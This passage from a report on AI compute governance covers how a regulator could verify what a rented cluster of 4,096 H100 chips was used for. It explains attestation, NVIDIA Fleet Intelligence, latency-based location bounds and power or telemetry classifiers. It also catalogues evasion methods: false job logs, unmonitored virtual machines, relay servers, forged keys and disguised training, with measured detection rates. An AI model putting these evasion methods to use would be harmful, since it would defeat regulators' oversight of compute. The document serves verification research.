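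The verifier cannot rule out that the customer trained a smaller model. The 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train one with 8 billion weights on nearly 8 trillion tokens, and is almost four times the European Commission's rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. The customer could also have extended its declared fine-tuning run, which used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example. The one-third rule allowed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run would have exceeded this if the customer had spent all the unexplained hours on it at more than about 53 per cent utilisation.

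The verifier should next ask when and where the unexplained hours occurred. They could come from 123 chips running throughout the rental, the whole cluster running for 65 hours, or thousands of short gaps between jobs. Normal scheduling would produce short gaps scattered across the cluster. If the same 16 servers were missing from the job list every night, the verifier should ask for their one-second power and activity readings.

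Suppose the host's answers, checked against repair tickets and power readings, give this result:

| Use of the unexplained hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Maintenance of the whole cluster | 32,768 |
| Servers out of service after chip failures | 6,720 |
| Idle between jobs, with matching low power readings | 150,000 |
| Still unexplained | 75,933 |

The last row is still enough for about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and 27 rentals with the original 3 per cent gap would supply 10²⁵ FLOP. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases a temporary shutdown. They also suggest partial penalties, so that nobody can build up a serious violation from many small doubtful gaps.

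False declarations could hide far more compute than the unexplained remainder. If a tenth of the declared hours went into secret training, that would supply about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the remainder. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the declared jobs took place, for instance by re-running samples of them.

A customer can also hide other work by overstating how long a genuine job took. Baker and colleagues suggest counting only the chip-hours that efficient software would have needed for each job. Suppose the customer lists 600,000 chip-hours for a training run of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 50 per cent utilisation, the run needs only about 365,000, so the verifier would add the other 235,000 to the unexplained hours. But the customer's figure implies a utilisation of about 30 per cent, which is quite normal, so an honest customer with slow software would fail this test. Baker and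 colleagues propose basing the standard on what developers achieve in practice, and helping honest customers to reach it.

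## Attesting to hardware and software

Comparing records can expose some false log entries, but the host still writes many of those records. With remote attestation, the chip signs additional evidence that an outsider can check from a distance.

Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes three roles that engineers use for attestation. The attester is the machine that supplies the evidence, the "verifier" is a service that checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. In the invented case, the relying party is the regulator, and the service might belong to Intel or NVIDIA. This report calls the engineers' verifier the "checking service" to distinguish it from the regulator.

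### From the challenge to the decision

Suppose the regulator wants to check one of the eight H100s in server 216. It first sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip has to include that number in its signed answer, so the host cannot replay a good answer from last month.

The answer contains measurements, or hashes of software, that the hardware made at start-up. The first code to run usually sits in permanent memory, where nobody can change it. It hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the one after, and so on. The hardware combines the results in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

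new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

As in a hash-chained log, an altered program changes the final value, and no later program can restore the correct one.

Secure boot, a related feature, prevents a chip from starting firmware that lacks the maker's signature. Ruiloba Portilla explains that the chip needs only the maker's public key for this, so it doesn't have to hold a secret. For attestation, however, the chip must sign its answers with a private key, and anyone who obtained that key could forge the answers.

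The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together. The response includes a chain of certificates, in which NVIDIA certifies an intermediate key that is used to certify the chip's key. Without the chain, the regulator could not tell whose key had signed the data.

The checking service then compares the measurements with the maker's reference values. A sample result in the documentation for a checking service run by Intel (2026) includes these checks on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip to which the H100 belongs):

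| Check | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|
| The nonce matches | The host sent an old answer |
| The signature is valid | Someone changed the evidence after the chip signed it |
| The certificates lead back to NVIDIA and are still valid | The chip is not genuine, or NVIDIA no longer trusts its key |
| The firmware matches its reference values | Someone altered the firmware or installed an unapproved version |
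| The driver matches its reference values | The same, for the software that controls the GPU |
| Debugging is off | Someone could inspect or change the chip's work as it runs |

The service returns a signed result with an overall true-or-false verdict and details for each chip. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the regulator could check the whole hypothetical cluster with 512 requests, one per server.

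The regulator still has to decide which chips and firmware to accept. It could reject a genuine chip if its identifier is missing from the host's inventory, or firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature if it has a known security hole. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by Gloria Z (2026), recommends treating old versions as insecure as soon as a patch for such a hole comes out.

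### Why the processor has to take part

A program on the server's general-purpose processor determines what an H100 computes by sending it data and instructions, so checking the GPU alone does not cover that program. Intel therefore describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE and prefers to attest the processor and the GPU together.

For the combined check, the customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the host's hypervisor can start and stop the machine but cannot read its memory. The processor also measures the software that the machine loads. A small client program collects evidence from the processor and each GPU and sends it to Intel's service. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, which returns a signed result. Intel then verifies NVIDIA's signature and issues one answer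 covering the processor and the GPUs.

The virtual machine and the GPU also exchange keys and encrypt what they send each other. Otherwise a host could wait until both had passed the check and then tamper with the data travelling between them.

The check works only if both companies' services are running. If NVIDIA's is down or slow, Intel issues no result, and the nonce may expire before the client can try again. Intel also offers a version that examines GPU evidence locally, but it still fetches reference values from NVIDIA. The regulator should agree in advance on how soon a server must repeat a missed check, because otherwise a dishonest host could blame every gap on an outage.

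A bare-metal rental comes without a hypervisor from the host, so someone would have to install one before a confidential virtual machine could run.

### The code behind the hash

Suppose the processor reports the measurement a91c for the program on server 216. If nobody outside the customer's company has seen that program, the regulator learns only that the server started the same software as yesterday. To learn what the software does, the regulator needs to read the source code and confirm that it produces a91c.

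The cleanest way to confirm that a file was built from particular source code is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that few projects manage this yet. Many developers instead use an outside build service, such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that it made the file from a particular source. The regulator then has to trust the build service.

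Being able to read the code isn't enough if the measurement leaves out something that affects what the code does. A serving program might read a settings file that names the model to load or switches on a training function. If the hash doesn't cover that file, the customer can change what the server does and still report a91c. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed such omissions in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, and Gloria Z thinks they may be the most likely way for such a scheme to fail. A start-up measurement also doesn't cover later changes. Someone who exploits a flaw in the operating system could swap files after the server has passed its check.

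Customers will not want to publish software that gives them an edge over competitors. They could show it to an inspector in confidence and publish only its hash. The weights can probably stay secret even from the inspector, who only needs to know what the program does with them. But Gloria Z is unsure whether inspectors can judge such complicated software when parts of it are hidden.

### Fleet Intelligence

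Many hosts already have access to a simpler service, NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence tool, which monitors data-centre GPUs and includes attestation for some of them. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a service run by NVIDIA, where the operator can view them.

The agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors. It also reports on the server's processor, disks, network and installed drivers. According to NVIDIA's documentation (2026), the agent uses less than 1 per cent of the processor's time and changes nothing on the machine. The code is open source, so customers can check that the agent does not copy their data. The agent can also write its readings to a file or send them to another compatible system, so a host could give a verifier a live copy.

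These readings cover much of the data request for the 4,096 chips, but they are only as reliable as the server they come from. The agent is ordinary software on a machine the operator controls, so the operator could modify it to report invented power figures.

Signed evidence from the chip is harder to fake. On supported GPUs, the agent requests measurements signed by the chip and forwards them to NVIDIA's checking service. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds each version of the GPU's firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. This check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it. Daily checks leave gaps, so a verifier who suspects a host should be able to demand a check without warning.

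NVIDIA supports monitoring on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The invented cluster's 4,096 H100s are Hopper chips, so NVIDIA's attestation would not cover them. The H100 is still capable of attestation, since Intel's combined service accepts it. A verifier who wants signed evidence from the cluster would have to use that service, with all the changes to the servers that it requires.

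Fleet Intelligence's location records are also weaker than they may appear, because operators enter them by hand. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators create "compute zones", such as a country or a data centre, and assign machines to them. A host could put a server in the wrong zone, by mistake or on purpose, and the inventory report would repeat the error.

The service keeps data for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting, far longer than the 30 days for which NVIDIA requires hosts to keep audit logs. Readings from the first day of the rental would still disappear about nine months after it ends. To keep all readings for a full year after the rental ends, the host would have to raise the retention period to 455 days.

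#### The requirement for non-US clouds

In December 2025, NVIDIA described the software as optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. By early November 2026, Southeast Asian cloud companies had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips.

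On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. It described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. NVIDIA also said it would keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery, and promised to apply the new US remote-access rules worldwide.

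NVIDIA gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, did not disclose how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. It can still pressure hosts by controlling who gets chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia, worried about another layer of compliance but said his firm would install the tool if that helped its customers get approved.

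The technical documentation does not fully support what the announcement says about older chips. If the host in the invented case were a Malaysian neocloud, it would have to run the agent on all 512 servers, and it might need the customer's permission if they were bare metal. BIS could then obtain an inventory and a history of readings. But for H100s, Fleet Intelligence would not supply signed proof that the listed chips were genuine, so inspectors would still need to examine them on site.

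It is also unclear how much NVIDIA will see. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer in early November, and its later statement describes a tool that customers use to verify their own chips. A host that shows BIS a report only during an audit has more opportunity to prepare than one whose data reaches an outsider every day.

### How response times bound location

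A zone entered by an operator is weak evidence of where a chip is, but the chip's response time can rule out some locations. In December 2025, PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* relayed a Reuters report that NVIDIA had built a tool to estimate a GPU's location from its delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. The tool was to support Blackwell chips first.

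The method relies on "landmarks", servers whose locations the verifier knows. A landmark sends the chip a message and times the reply. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use this formula:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The signal travels both ways, so the distance is at most half of what it could cover in the round-trip time. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance.

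Suppose the host claims that the 512 servers are in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometres of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 30 milliseconds wouldn't show which of the two places the chip is in, since both are within 3,000 kilometres. The host can delay a reply, and even traffic from an honest host often takes a slow route.

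*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a smuggler might shorten the delay with private high-speed connections. Signals in radio links and hollow fibres travel at close to the speed of light, the upper limit of roughly 300,000 kilometres per second. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip delay. The 2-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 300 kilometres of Singapore, which still excludes Shenzhen.

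Accuracy depends on how close the nearest landmark is. Alpay and Alpay tested the idea on rented machines. For one in Sofia, the tightest limit they obtained was 3,168 kilometres, too loose to exclude Reykjavik. They did much better with an NVIDIA B200, using 169 volunteer-run probes around the world. The fastest credible reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of the probe that received it. Together the probes placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false sites. They had to discard one probe because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position. A verifier should therefore run its own landmarks, or at least confirm where they are.

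#### Making sure the right chip replies

A smuggler could also leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer on behalf of chips in Shenzhen. Attestation can prevent this, because the landmark sends a nonce and accepts only an answer signed with the chip's key. The computer in Johor doesn't have the key, and relaying the nonce to Shenzhen and back would add at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Signing time also counts as distance, so a 5-millisecond signature adds 500 kilometres to the limit.

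Alpay and Alpay propose an alternative for GPUs on which renters cannot use attestation. Each chip has small, stable differences in how long its cores take to reach different parts of its memory, and a program can record the pattern as a fingerprint. They argue correctly that a substitute could not reproduce this fingerprint. In the B200 test, however, the probes timed a reply from one of the server's network ports, and any computer could have sent that reply. It seems the fingerprint would prevent substitution only if it were part of the timed reply.

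Tee and Happel suggest in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that fingerprints could also help when someone has extracted a chip's key. In small-scale tests, they re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs.

GPS would be a poor substitute for landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake GPS signals, and that the signals often don't get through data-centre walls. Landmarks are fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

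A verifier cannot use response times to locate a chip that is switched off. A smuggler could divert a shipment before anyone plugged in the chips, and the landmarks would receive no reply. The verifier needs a delivery record to know that a reply is overdue.

### Genuine chips, unknown work

A GPU runs the same firmware whether it trains a model or serves one, so all 4,096 chips in the hypothetical case could be genuine, run approved firmware and sit in the declared building while the customer trained the large model it denies training. To verify a particular workload through attestation, the regulator needs a measured program that can do only the declared work or that reliably records what it does.

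Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models, runs the models in confidential virtual machines. According to Gloria Z, each virtual machine first runs a small program, and the start-up measurement covers both this program and a settings file. The program enforces the settings, obtains attestations from the attached GPUs, and adds the results to the report that the hardware signs. A user's software checks this report before it sends any data. A regulator could make the same check without seeing users' messages.

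The customer in the invented case could adapt this design to prove which model it served. The settings file would contain a hash of the model's weights, and the first program would stop if the weights it loaded did not match the hash. The regulator would get the correct hash from the model's developer and could then confirm that server 216 had loaded the declared model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues saw no way for a host to confirm this without looking at the customer's code or data.

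Serving software often reduces the precision of a model's weights after loading them, to save memory. The program has to calculate that hash after this step, because otherwise someone may be able to change the model without detection.

The small training runs need a separate program, which could record the number of weights and training tokens in each run and add them to a tamper-evident log as it worked. Those two numbers are the inputs to the formula for training compute, so the regulator could calculate each run's FLOP from figures that the customer had no chance to edit.

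Even then, the regulator would know only about the virtual machines it checked. The host's hypervisor could start a second one, with a different model and no monitoring, and checking the first would not reveal it. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole in this plan", and calculates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1 per cent of the invented cluster could perform about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP over the rental, slightly more than the European Commission's rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. The regulator would have to compare the attested jobs with the chip inventory and the power readings to see whether any capacity was unaccounted for.

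#### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows some jobs down because the server has to encrypt data on its way to the GPU and decrypt what comes back. The GPU's arithmetic runs about as fast as before. A job that keeps its data in the GPU's memory should therefore lose little speed, while one that constantly exchanges data with the CPU could lose much more. The customer can measure the slowdown by running the same job on the same server with confidential computing on and then off.

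The result also affects the compute accounts. If protection made the invented cluster 5 per cent slower, its total at 40 per cent utilisation would fall from 1.26 × 10²⁵ to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier who didn't know about the slowdown might look for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of work that never took place.

Purely mathematical proofs could show, without relying on trusted hardware, that a particular model produced an answer. But Gloria Z notes that they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. A customer might accept a small slowdown to satisfy a regulator, but not one that would require a thousand times as many chips.

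### How far to trust a TEE

The best argument for using TEEs in oversight is that a regulator could check how a company handles data without collecting the data. Gloria Z worries that governments will otherwise present mass surveillance as necessary for AI safety. Another argument is that a regulator could add its own requirements to systems companies are already building. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed private AI services around TEEs because their users want privacy, so they already have a commercial reason to fix the flaws and publish code for outsiders to check.

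This argument is convincing for ordinary regulation, but commercial demand is unlikely to produce defences against a foreign intelligence service, because a company that wants to reassure its users has little reason to pay for them.

#### The manufacturer's keys

Every attestation requires trusting the company that made the chip. Anyone who controls NVIDIA's signing keys could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist and sign whatever measurements they liked. A US regulator checking a US customer may accept that risk, but China would have good reason to reject it in a treaty, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies and the US government could pressure them.

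The parties could spread the risk by requiring signatures from several companies in different countries. Chip makers could also publish the designs of their security components, as the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects do. Outsiders could then check the designs for mistakes, although they would still have to trust the factory to follow them. Gloria Z considers reliance on the makers' keys the biggest unsolved problem.

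#### Frequent software changes

Every update to a measured program changes its hash. If the customer in the hypothetical case updated its serving software once a week, the regulator would have about 13 versions to inspect over the rental. An inspector who needed two weeks for each version would fall further behind with every update.

Delaying updates until an inspector has approved them is also unsafe, because some fix security holes that would let an attacker defeat the attestation. The regulator could allow urgent fixes immediately and inspect them afterwards, provided the customer had already lodged the source code and the new hash. Keeping the program small also helps, because tools that a serving system does not need, such as remote login, add code to inspect and ways to alter the machine while it runs.

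#### A host with physical access

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some TEEs. The makers usually respond that they designed TEEs mainly to stop software attacks, and that operators must physically protect the machines with measures such as locked cages and cameras.

That answer is reasonable only when the regulator trusts the host. The customer uses the servers remotely, and the host can keep everyone else out of the room. If the host is the suspect, the company responsible for the locks and cameras has a motive to get past them. Gloria Z describes physical attacks as a serious problem especially for treaties, where the government under inspection may control the building and may have had physical access to the chips before the inspectors arrived.

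## Telling training from other work by hardware readings

Attesting a chip does not settle whether it trained a model or served one, but a verifier can look for signs in how much power the chip drew, how full its memory was, and how both changed over time. Researchers call this workload classification.

### Why training leaves a trace

Each step of training runs examples through the model (the forward pass), traces the error back to each weight (the backward pass), and then updates the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes.

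Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the finished model on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A customer can slow the work down or spread it out, but cannot train without the backward pass. High energy use doesn't prove that training took place, though, because running the finished model on three times as many tokens takes about the same amount of arithmetic as training.

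The verifier can learn more from the repeating pattern of phases, in which the weight update stands out most. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current flowing into a chip and found that it dips briefly during the update. They think this happens because the chip spends most of the update moving weights in and out of memory, which takes less power than multiplying.

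During inference, reading the prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, while writing the answer one token at a time leaves them idle while data arrives from memory. A service that reads long prompts and writes short answers can therefore look like training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. A rule based on that ratio alone would have wrongly flagged about a third of the configurations as training, so a classifier also has to use changes in the readings over time.

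### Building and testing a classifier

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 ran inference, and 185 did other work, such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. Once a second, they took nine readings: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out. NVIDIA's chips report all nine in normal operation, so collecting them does not noticeably slow the customer's work.

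They then cut the recordings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 numbers for each one, such as its average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. They used these numbers and the correct labels to build a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether its power varied by more than a set amount, to classify it. Combining the trees' results gives a probability that the window contains training.

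A classifier can score well by memorising its examples, so the test must use cases it has not seen. Neighbouring windows from one run are nearly identical, so putting one in the examples and another in the test would make the test far too easy. Rahman and Tajdari therefore kept all the windows from a run together. They built the forest on four fifths of the runs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every run.

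| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows that the classifier labelled correctly |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that it flagged |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it flagged by mistake |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of flagged windows that really were training |

They also left each GPU model out of the classifier's examples in turn and then tested the classifier on that model, using only undisguised work. It was right every time on eight of the nine models, including both versions of the H100, and almost every time on the B200. That is encouraging for the invented case, because a verifier may not have H100 recordings from the same host. But the examples need to come from varied hardware, since classifiers built on a single consumer chip often got fewer than half the windows right on data-centre chips.

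Finally, someone has to choose the probability at which the classifier raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more training but flags more work that isn't training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a low threshold from a regulator looking for secret training and a high one from a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers.

### A probe on the power cable

Rahman and Tajdari's readings, like those from Fleet Intelligence, come from software, and whoever controls that software could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. The verifier would need readings signed by hardware if the customer controls the operating system on a bare-metal server, or if the host is under suspicion.

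Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cable of a single H200 and measured the magnetic field produced by the current, so they did not need the server's software. The 930 genuine recordings, each five seconds long, came from 17 open-weight language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on language models that were not in its training data. They sampled the current about 10 million times a second, but accuracy was still around 95 per cent at 38,000 samples a second, so a cheaper recorder might be enough.

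This accuracy is not directly comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp sorted the work into three groups instead of two and used much shorter recordings. Their inference traces also covered only prompt processing, so the classifier had no examples of a chip generating answers.

Kimpson later tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one trained only on genuine traces wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of prompt-reading windows but completely missed one hidden training run. The other, which was also trained on disguised training, caught that run but flagged every prompt-reading window as training. Kimpson ran a model with 168 million weights, whereas the smallest in the original study had about 4 billion, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the published accuracy which way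 each classifier would fail, so the verifier should test a classifier on the customer's own declared work before relying on its alarms.

The verifier can also compare software readings with an electricity meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this with a smart plug on a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the whole computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU reported. During some kinds of disguised training, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because the disguise gave the main processor extra work that the GPU's readings did not include. In the invented case, the verifier could look for such gaps by comparing the chip activity and server power records it requested.

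### Other readings and their costs

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed counters inside the chip to check the size of a model running inference. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on three GPU models, one of them the H100, with claimed sizes a quarter above and below the real one. The method would not detect training, but it could expose a customer that claims to serve a model with 70 billion weights while actually serving one with 400 billion. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a one-second job would take between 13 and 54 seconds. A verifier could therefore use the method only for occasional spot checks.

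In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that the verifier cannot trust either the host or the chip's firmware. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work. In their tests, larger language models running on the same chip generally caused longer delays.

A second kind of test fills most of the chip's memory with random data and later sends a query that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there. In a test of an H100 using 60 gigabytes of data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had been moved to the server's main memory.

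The timed puzzles raised power use and slowed the language model throughout the test. The memory test barely affected speed or power use, but it would leave only 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100, so it seems best suited to chips that the customer says are idle. Monfared and colleagues ran their puzzles alongside inference but not training, and they report no error rates, so their results show only that a chip is busy.

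| Reading | What it can identify | What the verifier must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Training or other work | The software that collects and sends the readings | Very little |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Training, inference or non-AI work | Its own probe, and the seals that protect it | A probe for each chip, and access to the site |
| Detailed counters (Xu and colleagues) | Size of the model in use | The software that reads the counters | Work runs 13 to 54 times slower |
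| Timed puzzles and memory tests (Monfared and colleagues) | Whether the chip is busy or its memory is in use | Neither the host nor the chip's firmware | Power and speed, or most of the chip's memory |

### What disguise achieves and what it costs

A customer can try to hide training by changing how the job runs. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier against 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving it after each one. In the most demanding test, they rebuilt the classifier without any examples of one family and checked whether it still recognised that family as training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 traces of four disguises and tested them in a similar way.

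| Disguise that the classifier had not seen | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: average of 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internal workings | 95.2% |
| The hardest of those 18 | 59.1% |
| The four families that used several GPUs | At least 99.6% each |
| Two families designed with access to its internal workings | 87.4% and 42.6% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: three of their four disguises | At least 99% |
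| Their fourth disguise | 48–88% |
| The same disguise, with an added rule for spotting weight updates | At least 98% |

Rahman and Tajdari's average across all 20 families is 92.2 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2 per cent, but that figure is the classifier's overall accuracy.

Once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the classifier, it detected that disguise every time. A verifier therefore gains a lot by inventing its own disguises and updating the classifier regularly. The low score of 42.6 per cent is also a reason to keep the current version secret, since customers who could study it would know what to avoid.

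Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule checks directly for the dip in current during a weight update. They tuned it to raise no false alarms on their genuine recordings. When they tuned it on only part of the recordings and tested it on the rest, it raised some false alarms.

Disguise also slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the disguises cut speed by between 28.1 and 69.3 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning in four of their models. If the same losses applied to the invented cluster at 40 per cent utilisation, its 90-day total of 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 9.1 × 10²⁴ of useful training, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A customer with very efficient software might still exceed the threshold, because at 60 per cent utilisation the smallest slowdown would leave about 1.36 × 10²⁵. Nobody has measured the slowdown on a cluster of this size.

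### Forty alarms from a thousand jobs

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when training is rare. Suppose a host runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would flag 98.9 per cent of the training jobs, or about ten, and 3.06 per cent of the others, or about 30.

| | Training | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
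| Flagged | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 960 | 960 |

Only one alarm in four would be correct. Precision was higher in the study, at 97.4 per cent, because about 62 per cent of the runs were training, so there was much less non-training work to flag by mistake.

The rates apply to 30-second windows, and a job can last for days. An inference job that runs for 24 hours has 2,880 windows. If errors occurred at random, the classifier would flag about 88 of them, and a verifier who reacted to every flag would investigate every job. A better rule is to wait until a large share of a job's windows look like training. This filters out scattered errors, but it would still flag an unusual inference job that resembles training throughout. The published figures do not show how many errors are of each kind.

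#### Using the customer's declarations

The customer's job list can explain some of the alarms. Suppose eight of the ten training jobs were small runs the customer had declared. The verifier can match those eight alarms to the declared servers and times, which leaves 32 to investigate. Two of these are hidden training jobs and 30 are false alarms.

The verifier can then check the external traffic log, which does not depend on how the chip behaves, to see whether a supposed serving job was sending answers to users. Suppose this check clears 90 per cent of the innocent jobs and wrongly clears 5 per cent of the training jobs. Applying it to all 40 original alarms would leave between nine and ten training jobs and about three innocent ones, so about three in four of the remaining alarms would be correct. A second classifier that used the same chip readings would help much less, because it would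 probably make many of the same mistakes.

Kimpson's method compares a chip's current with recordings of declared work. An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, whether or not it was training. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while a classifier trained to recognise AI training did not flag it. The alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but the verifier would still have had to find out what the work was.

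Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong, so that it doesn't react to isolated errors. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 4,096 separately monitored chips would produce about 465 false alarms an hour. The verifier would need a second threshold, for example investigating only when many chips raise the alarm together.

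The recordings of declared work need as much care as the monitor itself. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But the monitor could miss hidden training, without any sign of a fault, if the recordings included training. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. The verifier should also run known training from time to time to confirm that the alarm still goes off. That training should closely resemble the declared work, because a faulty monitor may still catch an obvious case.

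Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation. The verifier could investigate it as it would unexplained chip-hours, and re-run a sample of the declared work if doubts remained. Re-running also helps to estimate how much compute was used, which is a separate question. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* estimates that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a shorter, faster number format. Under the strictest conditions studied, which included re-running the declared work, the estimate fell to about 6 per cent.

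### From eight chips to 4,096

None of these classification experiments covered more than one server. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs, while Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each measured one GPU. The invented cluster has 512 servers, and nobody has published a comparable test near that size.

A large training run should be easier to detect than a small one, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data at regular intervals. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on several GPUs, these exchanges gave the classifier more information to use.

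The verifier also has many chances to notice a large run. At 40 per cent utilisation, training with 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would occupy about 3,250 of the 4,096 chips around the clock. Even if the classifier recognised only 43 per cent of their windows, it would flag around 1,400 chips at any moment, compared with an average of about 125 false alarms if there were no training. These figures assume that errors on different chips are independent, which is optimistic, because the classifier may misclassify all the chips working on the same job at once.

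#### One meter for the whole building

A verifier could also measure the power draw of the entire data centre. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in simulated data. Their method allows for gradual changes in rhythm when a slow or overheated chip holds up the others. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

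They also simulated eight ways to disguise training, and only one defeated the method. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of training runs disguised this way, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

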